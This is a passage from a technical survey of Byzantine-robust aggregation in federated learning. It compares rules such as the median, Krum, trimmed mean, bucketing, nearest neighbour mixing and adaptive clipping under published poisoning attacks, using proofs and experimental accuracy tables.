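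The bias in one round is small, but it accumulates over many rounds. Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of clients reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50% when every client drew its data from the same distribution.

This attack can shift the Byzantine vector further when clients hold skewed data, because the squared shifts $(z\sigma_k)^2$ over all parameters add up to $z^2$ times the variance of the honest vectors. For the ten offsets of the untrained digit classifier, with $z=1$ and batches of 100 examples, the variance is 0.009 if all clients have the same class mix, and the shift has a length of about 0.09. With a symmetric Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1, the variance is about 0.45 and the shift 0.67, seven times as long. *SpectralKrum* (2025), a paper on a geometric defence, makes the same point about filters that work parameter by parameter, where honest variation under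 skew already comes close to the detection threshold.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack on the direction of the server's step. The loss falls only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the honest mean gradient. When that mean is small, an aggregate can be close to it and still point the wrong way. In one example, three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the server steps in the direction that increases the loss.

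The general argument for the median covers the worst case, $n=2f+1$. If all $f$ Byzantine values lie below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. In any list of $m$ numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest is at least $\sigma/\sqrt{m-1}$ below the mean. The median therefore has the wrong sign whenever the honest mean $g$ of that parameter is positive and

$$g<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}} .$$

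With 25 clients and 12 Byzantine ones, this happens once $g$ is below 0.29 standard deviations. The honest mean goes to zero near a stationary point, so the condition eventually holds unless the spread shrinks too. Xie and colleagues prove their theorem for clients with the same expected gradient, where the spread comes from sampling. But the inequality holds for any list of numbers, so it also applies to lasting differences between clients. Fewer Byzantine clients move the median less. For example, five out of 25 can shift it only to the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values, which is about 0.3 standard deviations from the mean if those values are normally distributed.

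Sending large values does not work against Krum, so Xie and colleagues have all Byzantine clients send the same short vector, $-\epsilon\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the honest mean and $\epsilon$ is small and positive. The copies are at distance zero from each other, which lowers their scores. Suppose five of 25 clients are Byzantine, and the honest vectors have equal lengths and equal distances from each other. Krum scores each vector by its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Four of a Byzantine vector's neighbours are copies, so only 14 distances add to its score. An honest vector has no copies, and its squared distance to each other honest vector is about twice its squared distance to $\bar x$. Krum therefore picks the Byzantine vector as long as that vector's squared distance from $\bar x$ is less than about 1.7 times the variance of the honest vectors. For small $\epsilon$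 this squared distance is close to $\|\bar x\|^2$, so Krum can pick a vector that points against the honest mean whenever $\|\bar x\|^2$ is below that limit, as it often is under strong skew.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, measured how the damage from the A Little Is Enough attack changes with skew. They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and compared Dirichlet parameters of 0.7 and 0.3, where the lower value gives more skew. The accuracy of the median fell from 34.0% at 0.7 to 25.6% at 0.3. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring vectors instead of returning one, fell from 31.0% to 12.2%. Bulyan, which selects vectors with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean, fell from 44.7% to 28.2%. The geometric median reached only 18.1% and 20.1%.

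### Discarding honest outliers

A server can exclude Byzantine vectors by averaging fewer vectors, but it then excludes honest ones too. Suppose nine honest clients each send the value 1, and a tenth honest client, the only one with data on a rare disease, sends 11. The honest mean is 2, but a rule that drops the tenth client as an outlier returns 1. The rule makes the same error in every round, so the model never learns about the disease.

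Liu and colleagues saw both sides of this trade-off. Under skew, rules that try to keep all honest vectors, such as Multi-Krum and the geometric median, let in many more Byzantine ones. The median and Bulyan kept the Byzantine vectors out, but accuracy fell anyway because honest vectors went with them. The researchers' own method cuts each vector into short pieces, scores the clients piece by piece and averages the $n-f$ clients with the lowest scores. They also tried it with a wrong estimate of $f$. With 20% Byzantine clients, removing 30% of all clients gave lower accuracy than removing 10% for five of the six scoring rules. For Multi-Krum, it was 50.5% against 54.3%, compared with 55.7% when the server removed exactly 20%. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the explanation that follows it agrees with the numbers.)

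Those clients were artificial. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on medical datasets that keep the natural division between institutions: four hospitals with heart-disease patients, six regions with breast-cancer patients and six dermatology centres with images of skin lesions. The models were small, and for the skin images Malkani trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed image network.

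In one set of runs, every institution was honest but the server guarded against one attacker. On the skin images, plain averaging with equal weights reached 49.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that counts every class equally. Centered clipping reached 49.4%, the trimmed mean 46.5%, the median 44.3%, the geometric median 44.2% and Krum 23.2%.

The medians, the trimmed mean and centered clipping gave the least influence to institutions whose updates were farthest from the others. On the skin images, the farthest was often the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the training data. The median cut that centre's influence to 0.48 of an equal share and the geometric median cut it to 0.43, while the smallest centre, with 1.9% of the images, gained influence. Compared with averaging, the geometric median raised accuracy on the smallest centre's patients from 76.6% to 91.3% but lowered accuracy across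 all patients. On the breast-cancer data, Krum picked the smallest region, with 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would give. Krum scored 69.0 for ranking patients by risk, compared with 82.0 for averaging.

Discounting an outlier is not always harmful. On the heart data, the hospital with the most distant updates was the smallest, with 30 training patients. The median gave it half the weight it would have in an equal average, yet scored 72.8% against 70.9% for that average. The score for the worst-served hospital also rose, from 66.6% to 69.8%.

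Weighting clients by the size of their datasets can fail to restore the lost influence, because the weighted median returns the update of any client that holds more than half of the weight. This happened on the skin images, where the other five centres had almost no influence. When the largest centre attacked, accuracy under the weighted median fell to between 11.7% and 12.6% for every attack except A Little Is Enough.

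Malkani also separated the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data, by comparing each attacked run with a matching run that left out the attacking hospital. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted versions of the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data were missing, and only another 2.3 to 3.8 because of what it sent. These figures exclude the A Little Is Enough attack, because Malkani's version used the attacker's own honest update, which would have distorted the comparison.

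In a separate test of that attack on the heart data, the Byzantine vector was one standard deviation from the honest mean. This attack did the least damage on average, but it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median. Under plain averaging, that hospital's accuracy hardly changed.

### Recent tests with stronger skew

Tests on standard image datasets use more skew and more attackers. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, and drew the clients' shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.1$. The attackers knew every honest update and tuned the strength of their attack. A mixing step helped all the standard robust rules by first replacing each vector with an average of its nearest neighbours.

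The table gives the accuracy under A Little Is Enough. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Rule | Identical data, one local step, no momentum | Identical data, ten local steps, momentum | Skewed data, one local step, no momentum | Skewed data, ten local steps, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no mixing | 10.1% | 78.6% | 10.0% | 23.6% |
| Median | 10.0% | 80.6% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.0% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
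| Geometric median | 10.0% | 80.8% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 79.9% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| Centered clipping | 10.0% | 80.5% | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| PRODIGY | 77.4% | 84.4% | 55.9% | 57.2% |

Without momentum or extra local steps, the standard rules failed even when clients held identical data, so mini-batch noise alone was enough for the attacks to succeed. Adding momentum and ten local steps restored accuracy on identical data to about 80%. The same changes barely helped on skewed data, although the rules reached 70% to 77% there without an attack. This is consistent with momentum averaging out noise but not the differences between clients.

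The median also does worse as the number of attackers grows. With 20 clients, ten local steps and no momentum, it scored 51.3% against two Byzantine clients, 32.0% against four and 17.5% against six. Differences in how the data look can have the same effect as label skew. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds a different writer's characters, the medians, trimmed mean and Krum all scored 5% to 6% with 6 of 20 clients Byzantine and no momentum, compared with about 88% without an attack.

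PRODIGY, the method of Ergisi and colleagues, gives a client a high score if its vector is fairly close to the others, but lowers the score if its nearest neighbours are almost identical, as colluding clients' vectors usually are. This works well against the A Little Is Enough attack, but the paper has no convergence proof. The method is weaker when Byzantine clients send the negative of their own gradients. Under this attack, on skewed data with momentum and ten local steps, it reached 46.7%, while plain averaging reached 64.0%, the best result of any rule. Ergisi and colleagues found that a reversed gradient can be closer to an honest client's gradient than another honest client's is, so a robust rule may drop the honest one.

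Averaging is still unsafe. When the attackers sent the honest clients' mean, reversed and scaled up by a factor of as much as 100, accuracy fell to 10.0% with averaging but was 67.2% with the median. Centered clipping, which does well in the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, fell to 36.5%. Its radius was fixed at 10, and its performance can be sensitive to that choice.

An $\alpha$ of 0.1 produces severe skew, and real clients may differ less. *Giskard* (2026), which tests a median designed for encrypted aggregation, uses such levels as stress tests to find where medians fail, not as typical deployments. Under moderate skew, its median remained competitive with other robust rules, even against attackers who knew every honest update.

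*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares momentum that clients compute before aggregation with momentum that the server applies afterwards. Its own method applies Nesterov's variant, which gives extra weight to the latest gradient, on the server. The experiments used $\alpha=0.1$ for MNIST (500 clients) and $\alpha=0.5$ for CIFAR-10 (40 clients) and a set of tweets (20 clients), and the main tests used Krum.

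Two of the client-momentum methods degraded severely on skewed MNIST under the mimic attack. On CIFAR-10, the Nesterov method beat the next best method under the same attack by 13.8 points with 20% Byzantine clients and by 10.2 points with 30%. On the tweets, with 30% Byzantine clients, it scored 72.3% under the mimic attack, its lowest result among the four attacks. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures of client momentum to clients' momentum vectors drifting apart when their data differ. Another possible reason is that less noise makes Krum more likely to pick the same client in every round, which the mimic attack relies on.

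Server momentum does not fix a failing aggregation rule. In a separate MNIST test of the Nesterov method, Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all collapsed under the A Little Is Enough attack, and only centered clipping reached high accuracy under all four attacks tested. In the convergence bound of Xu and colleagues, the error floor also depends on the quality of the aggregation rule, and momentum cannot remove the part of the error that the rule causes.

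## How close one round of aggregation comes to the honest average

The output of an aggregation rule with a small robustness coefficient $\kappa$ stays close to the honest average whenever the honest clients send similar updates, whatever the Byzantine clients send.

### What κ measures

Allouah and colleagues call a rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

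$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the group. The left side is the rule's squared error and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. The inequality must hold for every group because the server does not know which $n-f$ clients are honest.

In the earlier example, honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a Byzantine client sends 1000. The honest values have mean 4 and variance 12.5. The median of all five values is 3, so its squared error is 1, which is 0.08 times the variance. The median's coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible inputs.

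The definition is purely geometric, with no loss function, probability distribution or smoothness constant, so $\kappa$ has the same value for gradients, momentum vectors and parameter changes, whether or not the loss is smooth. Label skew increases the variance that $\kappa$ multiplies but leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. Smoothness matters only when a proof connects one round to the next, and there $\kappa$ multiplies $G^2$ in the error floor.

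An older definition, from the bucketing paper, allows for chance. Karimireddy and colleagues treat the vectors as random and assume that the expected squared distance between any two honest ones is at most $\rho^2$. A rule is $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust if, for every Byzantine fraction $\delta$ up to $\delta_{\max}$, its output $\hat x$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\le c\,\delta\,\rho^2 ,$$

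where $\bar x$ is the honest mean. The expectation covers the randomness in the vectors and any randomness in the rule, so a rule may do badly in some rounds if it does well on average. A bound with $\kappa$ leaves no room for bad rounds.

The older definition is also stricter in requiring the rule to return the exact average when $\delta$ is zero, which the median does not do for clients that hold +1 or −1. Because the average squared distance between two honest vectors is twice their variance, an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule meets the older definition with $c=\kappa n/(2f)$. $\kappa$ therefore has to shrink in proportion to $f/n$ to keep $c$ constant as the number of Byzantine clients falls.

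### Values for the standard rules

Allouah and colleagues prove these coefficients in the appendix of *Fixing by Mixing*. Krum here is the version that discards only the $f$ farthest vectors. The last column gives the values for 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, as in the paper's main MNIST test.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $n=17$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.67 |
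| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 8.35 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 8.35 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 3.85 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.44 |

The lower limit follows from an example in which $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If the clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. If the Byzantine clients are instead $f$ of those that sent 0, the rule receives the same values and still returns 0. But the honest mean is now $f/(n-f)$, so the squared error is $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest variance.

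As $f/n$ approaches zero, the lower limit and the coefficient of the trimmed mean also approach zero, while the proven values for Krum and the medians approach 6 and 4. This gap reflects a real difference between the rules. Allouah and colleagues give an example, with honest clients split almost evenly between −1 and +1, in which a single Byzantine client is enough to keep $\kappa$ at 1/3 or more for Krum and both medians.

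The constants in the table are upper bounds, and they are loose for the two coordinate-wise rules, whose exact values can be calculated directly. With 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, the median cannot exceed the ninth smallest of the 13 honest values. That value is furthest above the honest mean, relative to the spread, when eight honest clients send 0 and five send 1. If the Byzantine clients also send 1, the median is 1 and the honest mean is 5/13, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 8/5. The median's true $\kappa$ is therefore 1.6, about a fifth of the proven bound. Krum and the geometric median also return 1 on these inputs, so their coefficients are at least 1.6.

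The trimmed mean does even better. Raising a Byzantine value never lowers it, so it is highest when all four Byzantine values are enormous. The rule then drops those four and the four smallest honest values, which leaves the top nine of the 13 honest values. Their average can differ from the average of all 13 by at most $\sqrt{4/9}$ standard deviations. In general the bound is $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, which equals the lower limit. Allouah and colleagues show that a coordinate-wise rule has the same $\kappa$ for vectors as for single numbers, so both results hold for vectors of any length. The earlier bound of Karimireddy and colleagues for the median grew with the number of parameters.

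The error can be large even when $\kappa$ is optimal. With 4 Byzantine clients out of 17, the trimmed mean can miss the honest mean by two thirds of a standard deviation. When client data are strongly skewed, the standard deviation can exceed the norm of the honest mean.

### When the server misjudges f

The trimmed mean, Krum and most repairs need a value for $f$, so the server has to make a guess, $\hat f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* gives a lower limit for when $\hat f$ is too high and shows that a value that is too low can void the guarantee. If four clients are Byzantine and the trimmed mean drops only two values at each end, two Byzantine values can remain in the average and move it anywhere.

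If $\hat f\ge f$, a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ Byzantine clients cannot have a coefficient below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

For 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, this limit is 0.44 if the server correctly assumes four, 0.86 if it assumes six and 1.6 if it assumes eight, the most that any rule can tolerate. The median needs no estimate of $f$, but its exact coefficient equals the last figure, because dropping eight values from each end of 17 leaves only the median.

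### Bucketing

Bucketing, the repair that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the vectors more alike before the server applies an aggregation rule. The server shuffles the $n$ vectors, splits them into buckets of size $s$, averages each bucket and passes the averages to an ordinary rule.

In the earlier example, ten of the 21 honest clients hold +1 and eleven hold −1, so their mean is about −0.05 but their median is −1. With $s=2$, there are ten pairs and one client left over, and each mixed pair averages to 0. The median of the eleven averages is −1 only if no pair is mixed and the client left over holds −1. This happens in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand, and otherwise the median is 0.

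Averaging $s$ honest vectors divides their expected variance by $s$. However, one Byzantine vector can corrupt a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can rise by a factor of $s$. With 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and $s=2$, the rule receives nine averages. In about 66% of shuffles, the four Byzantine vectors land in different buckets and corrupt four of the nine averages. No rule can then have a coefficient below 4, whereas the lower limit for the original 17 vectors is 0.44. The variance has only halved, so the worst-case guarantee is weaker than before.

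Bucketing also gives no guarantee for a particular round. Allouah and colleagues point out that for any shuffle there are inputs whose variance does not fall, because the vectors within each bucket are identical. The guarantee of Karimireddy and colleagues therefore holds only in expectation. They prove that, with suitable buckets, Krum meets the $(\delta_{\max},c)$ definition for Byzantine fractions below a quarter and the geometric median meets it for fractions below a half.

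In their MNIST experiments, buckets of two helped every rule that had failed on skewed data. The table shows accuracy on the dataset with unequal digit frequencies and no attackers, and on the dataset sorted by digit when five of the 25 clients are Byzantine and use the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attackers | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
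| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Bucketing brings the geometric median close to plain averaging, which is the best possible result when the Byzantine clients send ordinary honest vectors. Under the mimic attack, Krum remains much worse than averaging even with bucketing. In another test, with 53 clients and centered clipping, larger buckets sped up training, but buckets of two were enough and still worked when nearly a quarter of the clients were Byzantine.

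In a later test, bucketing reduced the number of Byzantine clients that the rules could tolerate. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, trained on MNIST with 20 clients. They distributed half of the data at random and the other half in order of digit, and the Byzantine clients sent multiples of the honest mean that were longer than the honest vectors. The rules with bucketing failed once more than four clients were Byzantine, while the same rules without it tolerated at least six. With buckets of two, five Byzantine clients can corrupt five of the ten buckets, and no rule works when half of its inputs are corrupt.

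### Nearest neighbour mixing

Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM) chooses which vectors to average by distance rather than at random. For each received vector, the server finds the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including the vector itself, and replaces it with their average. The server then applies an ordinary robust aggregation rule to the $n$ averages.

For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 10 and 1000 with $f=1$, the four nearest neighbours of each honest value, counting itself, are the four honest values. Averaging each input's four nearest neighbours therefore replaces every honest value with the honest mean, 4, and replaces 1000 with 253.75. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median now all return 4.

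A Byzantine client can do more damage by sending a value closer to the honest ones. If it sends −5 instead, the nearest neighbours of 1 and 2 include −5 and leave out 10. The five values become 0.25, 0.25, 4, 4 and 0.25, whose median is 0.25. The median of the original values is 2, which is much closer to the honest average of 4. NNM increases the error here because it leaves the honest outlier, 10, out of the neighbourhoods of two honest clients.

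The proof of Allouah and colleagues limits this kind of damage. It has three steps:

1. For an honest client $i$, the mixed vector $y_i$ and the honest mean are both averages of $n-f$ vectors. The two sets differ in at most $f$ members each way.
2. Any Byzantine vector that enters $y_i$ must be among the nearest neighbours of $x_i$, so it cannot be arbitrarily far away. This gives a squared distance between $y_i$ and the honest mean of at most $4f/(n-f)$ times the average squared distance from $x_i$ to the honest vectors.
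3. Averaging over all honest clients doubles the factor, since the average squared distance between two honest vectors is twice their variance. The variance of the mixed honest vectors, plus the squared shift of their mean, is therefore at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance.

If the rule that follows has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

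The $\kappa$ in the bracket covers the rule's own error on the mixed vectors, and the 1 covers the shift of their mean.

For small Byzantine fractions this is a real gain. The bound shrinks in proportion to $f/n$ when $\kappa$ is constant, which is as fast as the lower limit does, and Allouah and colleagues call the combination optimal in this sense. The bound is smaller than the original $\kappa$ only if

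$$\frac{8f}{n-f}<\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+1}.$$

The right side is always below 1, so $8f$ must be less than $n-f$, which means $f<n/9$. Wang and colleagues quote the exact condition, $f/n<\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$. With Krum's proven coefficient, the limit is about 9.8% Byzantine clients. For the trimmed mean, the bound never improves.

With 17 clients, the bound for Krum improves only at $f=1$, from 6.4 to 3.7. At $f=4$ the bounds get worse, rising from 8.67 to 23.8 for Krum, from 8.35 to 23.0 for the medians and from 3.85 to 11.9 for the trimmed mean.

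The measured gain is nevertheless large at $f=4$. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST for 800 steps with 17 clients, a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1 and client momentum of 0.9. The four Byzantine clients used one of five attacks: A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires, reversed gradients, wrong labels and mimic. For the first two, the attackers searched at each step for the strength that pushed the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. The table gives accuracy under whichever attack did the most harm. Training without Byzantine clients reached 98.03%.

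| Rule | Alone | With bucketing ($s=2$) | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

The two entries of 42.80% are identical because a trimmed mean that drops four of nine buckets from each end is the median. The trimmed mean gains more than 50 points from NNM although its $\kappa$ is already optimal, so the worst case in the definition is a poor guide to results under these five attacks. Honest gradients do not fall in the worst possible pattern for a given rule, and Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain.

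NNM did worse than the alternatives under some attacks. Under A Little Is Enough, the geometric median reached 92.01% accuracy alone but 81.26% with NNM. Under reversed gradients, it reached 91.30% with bucketing and 86.33% with NNM. The advantage of NNM is that accuracy did not collapse under any attack. Still, its best worst-case accuracy was 19 points below that of training without Byzantine clients. All these accuracies are the highest that each run reached at any step, which overstates the performance of every method.

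Allouah and colleagues also tracked the ratio of the aggregation error to the honest spread at each step on CIFAR-10, with two of 17 clients (slightly more than one ninth) Byzantine. The ratio was consistently lower with NNM than with bucketing.

In their 2026 tests, Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit goes well beyond one ninth. With half of the data sorted by digit, the rules with NNM kept high accuracy with as many as nine Byzantine clients out of 20. But the same combinations failed with six Byzantine clients when more than 80% of the data was sorted. Strong skew spreads the honest vectors out, so the nearest neighbours of an honest client are more likely to include Byzantine ones.

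NNM adds computation because the server must compare every pair of vectors. Krum also requires these comparisons, but the median and the trimmed mean do not.

### Adaptive robust clipping

In all the MNIST runs of the NNM experiments, Allouah and colleagues also clipped gradients to a length of at most 2, a common practice in deep learning, and remarked that this might help the aggregation. Some of the same researchers later found that earlier successes had depended on clipping more than anyone had noticed. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) reported this in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, which became the ICLR 2025 paper *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*.

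Clipping vectors to a fixed length breaks the guarantee. Suppose all honest clients send the same vector of length 10 and the server clips every vector to length 2. The honest variance is zero, so a robust rule must return the common vector exactly. The clipped rule is off by 8, so no finite $\kappa$ satisfies the guarantee. In an MNIST test with ten honest and three Byzantine clients, fixed clipping helped against reversed gradients but failed completely against wrong labels.

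Adaptive robust clipping, or ARC, takes the length from the vectors themselves:

1. The server sorts the received vectors by length.
2. It computes $k=\lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f)\rfloor$.
3. It shortens the $k$ longest vectors to the length of the next one in the list, and passes everything on to NNM and an ordinary rule.

With 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, $k=6$, so the six longest vectors shrink to the length of the seventh. At least three of the seven longest come from honest clients, so no Byzantine vector ends up longer than the longest honest one. The only parameter to tune is $f$.

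Combining a rule of coefficient $\kappa$ with ARC gives a coefficient of at most $\kappa+2f/(n-2f)$. For $f=4$ and $n=17$, the added term is 0.89. Because $\kappa$ is never below $f/(n-2f)$, the new coefficient is at most three times the old one. The worst-case guarantee therefore still holds with clipping, though it does not improve.

The improvement is in a separate theorem, which assumes that every honest gradient at the initial parameters is no longer than some constant and that the fraction of Byzantine clients is just below the breakdown point. The general lower bound on the error goes to infinity as the fraction approaches that point, because it has to cover arbitrarily bad starting points. Clipping gradients to honest lengths prevents the Byzantine clients from moving the parameters far in a limited number of steps, so the error stays finite and is below the general bound when the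 fraction is close enough to the breakdown point.

The theorem applies only very close to the breakdown point. With $B=1$ in the $(G,B)$-dissimilarity, the breakdown point is one third, and the fraction of Byzantine clients must be below it by less than 1/2,560 of its value, which requires more than 2,560 clients. A lemma used to prove the theorem also needs a small correction. It states that with ARC, the output of any robust rule is never longer than the longest honest vector. If three clients send (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), however, ARC leaves them unchanged, and their coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), which is longer than any of them. The median is at most $\sqrt2$ times the limit, so the theorem probably holds with different constants.

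The experiments show an effect even in settings far from these conditions. On MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding essentially one digit, a single Byzantine client reduced the worst-case accuracy of the trimmed mean and the geometric median to about 15%, even with NNM. With ARC, both stayed above 85%. At $\alpha=0.1$, ARC raised the worst case from below 65% to just under 98%. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or higher and one Byzantine client, ARC made little difference, but with seven Byzantine clients alongside the ten honest ones at $\alpha=0.5$, the worst case was above 80% with ARC and below 40% without.

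The results below show the worst case over five attacks on CIFAR-10, with one Byzantine client among 17. Every rule includes nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM). Training without Byzantine clients reached 76.5% accuracy at $\alpha=0.2$ and 70% at $\alpha=0.075$.

| Rule | $\alpha=0.2$, no clipping | $\alpha=0.2$, ARC | $\alpha=0.075$, no clipping | $\alpha=0.075$, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
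| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

With one Byzantine client in 17, the Byzantine fraction is below one ninth, so NNM improves the bound for Krum and the medians. Without clipping, the geometric median with NNM still fell to 16%.

To test the role of the starting point, Allouah and colleagues multiplied a good set of initial parameters by a factor from 1 to 5. On the MNIST split with one digit per client, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 points at a factor of 1. The advantage began to shrink at a factor of 4, and at 5 accuracy ended near 10% both with and without ARC. Training with no Byzantine clients also failed at 5, so in this test ARC lost its benefit only where ordinary training failed too.

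### The truncated-quadratic rule

ARC and centered clipping both shorten long vectors but let them keep some influence. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves a bias and that the server should ignore distant vectors altogether. Their rule, published in July 2026, starts from a guess $v$ and repeats the step

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\|x_i-v\|\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

The rule leaves vectors within distance $\tau$ of $v$ unchanged and replaces all others with $v$. It is named after the loss it minimises, which is quadratic up to the radius $\tau$ and constant beyond it.

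For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 10 and 1000 and a radius of 8, starting from the median, the rule settles at 4, the honest mean. Repeated centered clipping with the same radius settles at 6, because the Byzantine client adds a clipped difference of 8 at every step, however far away it is. Wang and colleagues show that repeated centered clipping is equivalent to the Huber estimator, a classical compromise between the mean and the median. They also derive a formula for its bias, which grows with the spread of the honest vectors and the fraction of Byzantine clients.

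If all Byzantine vectors lie far away in the same direction, the formula gives a squared error of $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest variance. This is exactly the lower limit on $\kappa$, so the bias is less serious than it looks, since every rule must make an error at least that large on some input. The truncated-quadratic rule avoids this error for distant vectors, but an attacker who knows the truncation radius can place its vectors just inside it, where they count fully.

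Wang and colleagues prove the same coefficient for centered clipping and for their own rule. With $\delta=f/n$, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}} .$$

With 4 Byzantine clients out of 17, this value is 6.2, which is better than the proven values for Krum and the medians but worse than that for the trimmed mean. It remains finite for every Byzantine fraction below one half, whereas the original proof for centered clipping covered fractions only up to one tenth.

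The radius in the proof depends on the honest mean and variance, which the server does not know. Wang and colleagues replace the mean with the coordinate-wise median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from that median. In the five-client example, the median is 3 and the median distance is 2, so the estimated radius at the start is 4. The rule then ignores the honest 10 and settles at 2, which is further from the honest mean than the plain median is. On MNIST, the estimated radius did about as well as the true one across different numbers of Byzantine clients and levels of skew.

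The main MNIST tests used 20 clients and six attacks: random noise, A Little Is Enough, reversed gradients, scaled multiples of the honest mean, wrong labels and mimic. Wang and colleagues controlled the skew between clients by varying the share of the data they sorted by digit before dividing it up. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the six attacks.

| Rule | 5 Byzantine, 50% sorted | 7 Byzantine, 50% sorted | 6 Byzantine, 70% sorted |
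|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.6% | 65.0% | 10.2% |
| Geometric median | 21.6% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1% | 57.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9% | 31.7% | 10.3% |
| Huber (centered clipping) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Truncated-quadratic | 95.0% | 91.5% | 92.1% |

The new rule did better mainly against reversed gradients and scaled multiples of the honest mean, where the other rules collapsed. It was no better against attacks that stay within the spread of the honest gradients. With seven Byzantine clients, it scored 91.5% under the A Little Is Enough attack and 94.1% under the mimic attack, while the Huber rule scored 94.3% and 96.0%.

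The rules in the table ran without repairs such as bucketing or NNM. Wang and colleagues object to bucketing because it lowers the number of Byzantine clients a rule can tolerate, and to NNM because its bound helps only when the Byzantine fraction is small. Both also add computation. The researchers compared their rule with the repaired versions on MNIST under one attack, which sends scaled multiples of the honest mean. Their rule did better at every number of Byzantine clients and every level of skew tested. However, the attack's vectors are longer than the honest ones, which favors a rule that ignores everything beyond a radius.

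## The error that no algorithm can remove

The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ limits a rule's error in one round. If honest clients hold different data, neither later rounds nor a better method, even one that remembers what each client sent before, can eliminate that error in general. An honest client with unusual data can look exactly like an attacker, so the server must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them.

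### Two explanations for the same messages

Suppose $f$ of the $n$ clients send gradients of the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta-z\|^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=z$. The other $n-f$ clients send gradients of $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, which is lowest at zero. The server knows that $f$ clients are Byzantine, and two explanations fit everything it receives:

- The $z$ group is Byzantine. All honest clients then have the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, and the honest loss is lowest at 0.
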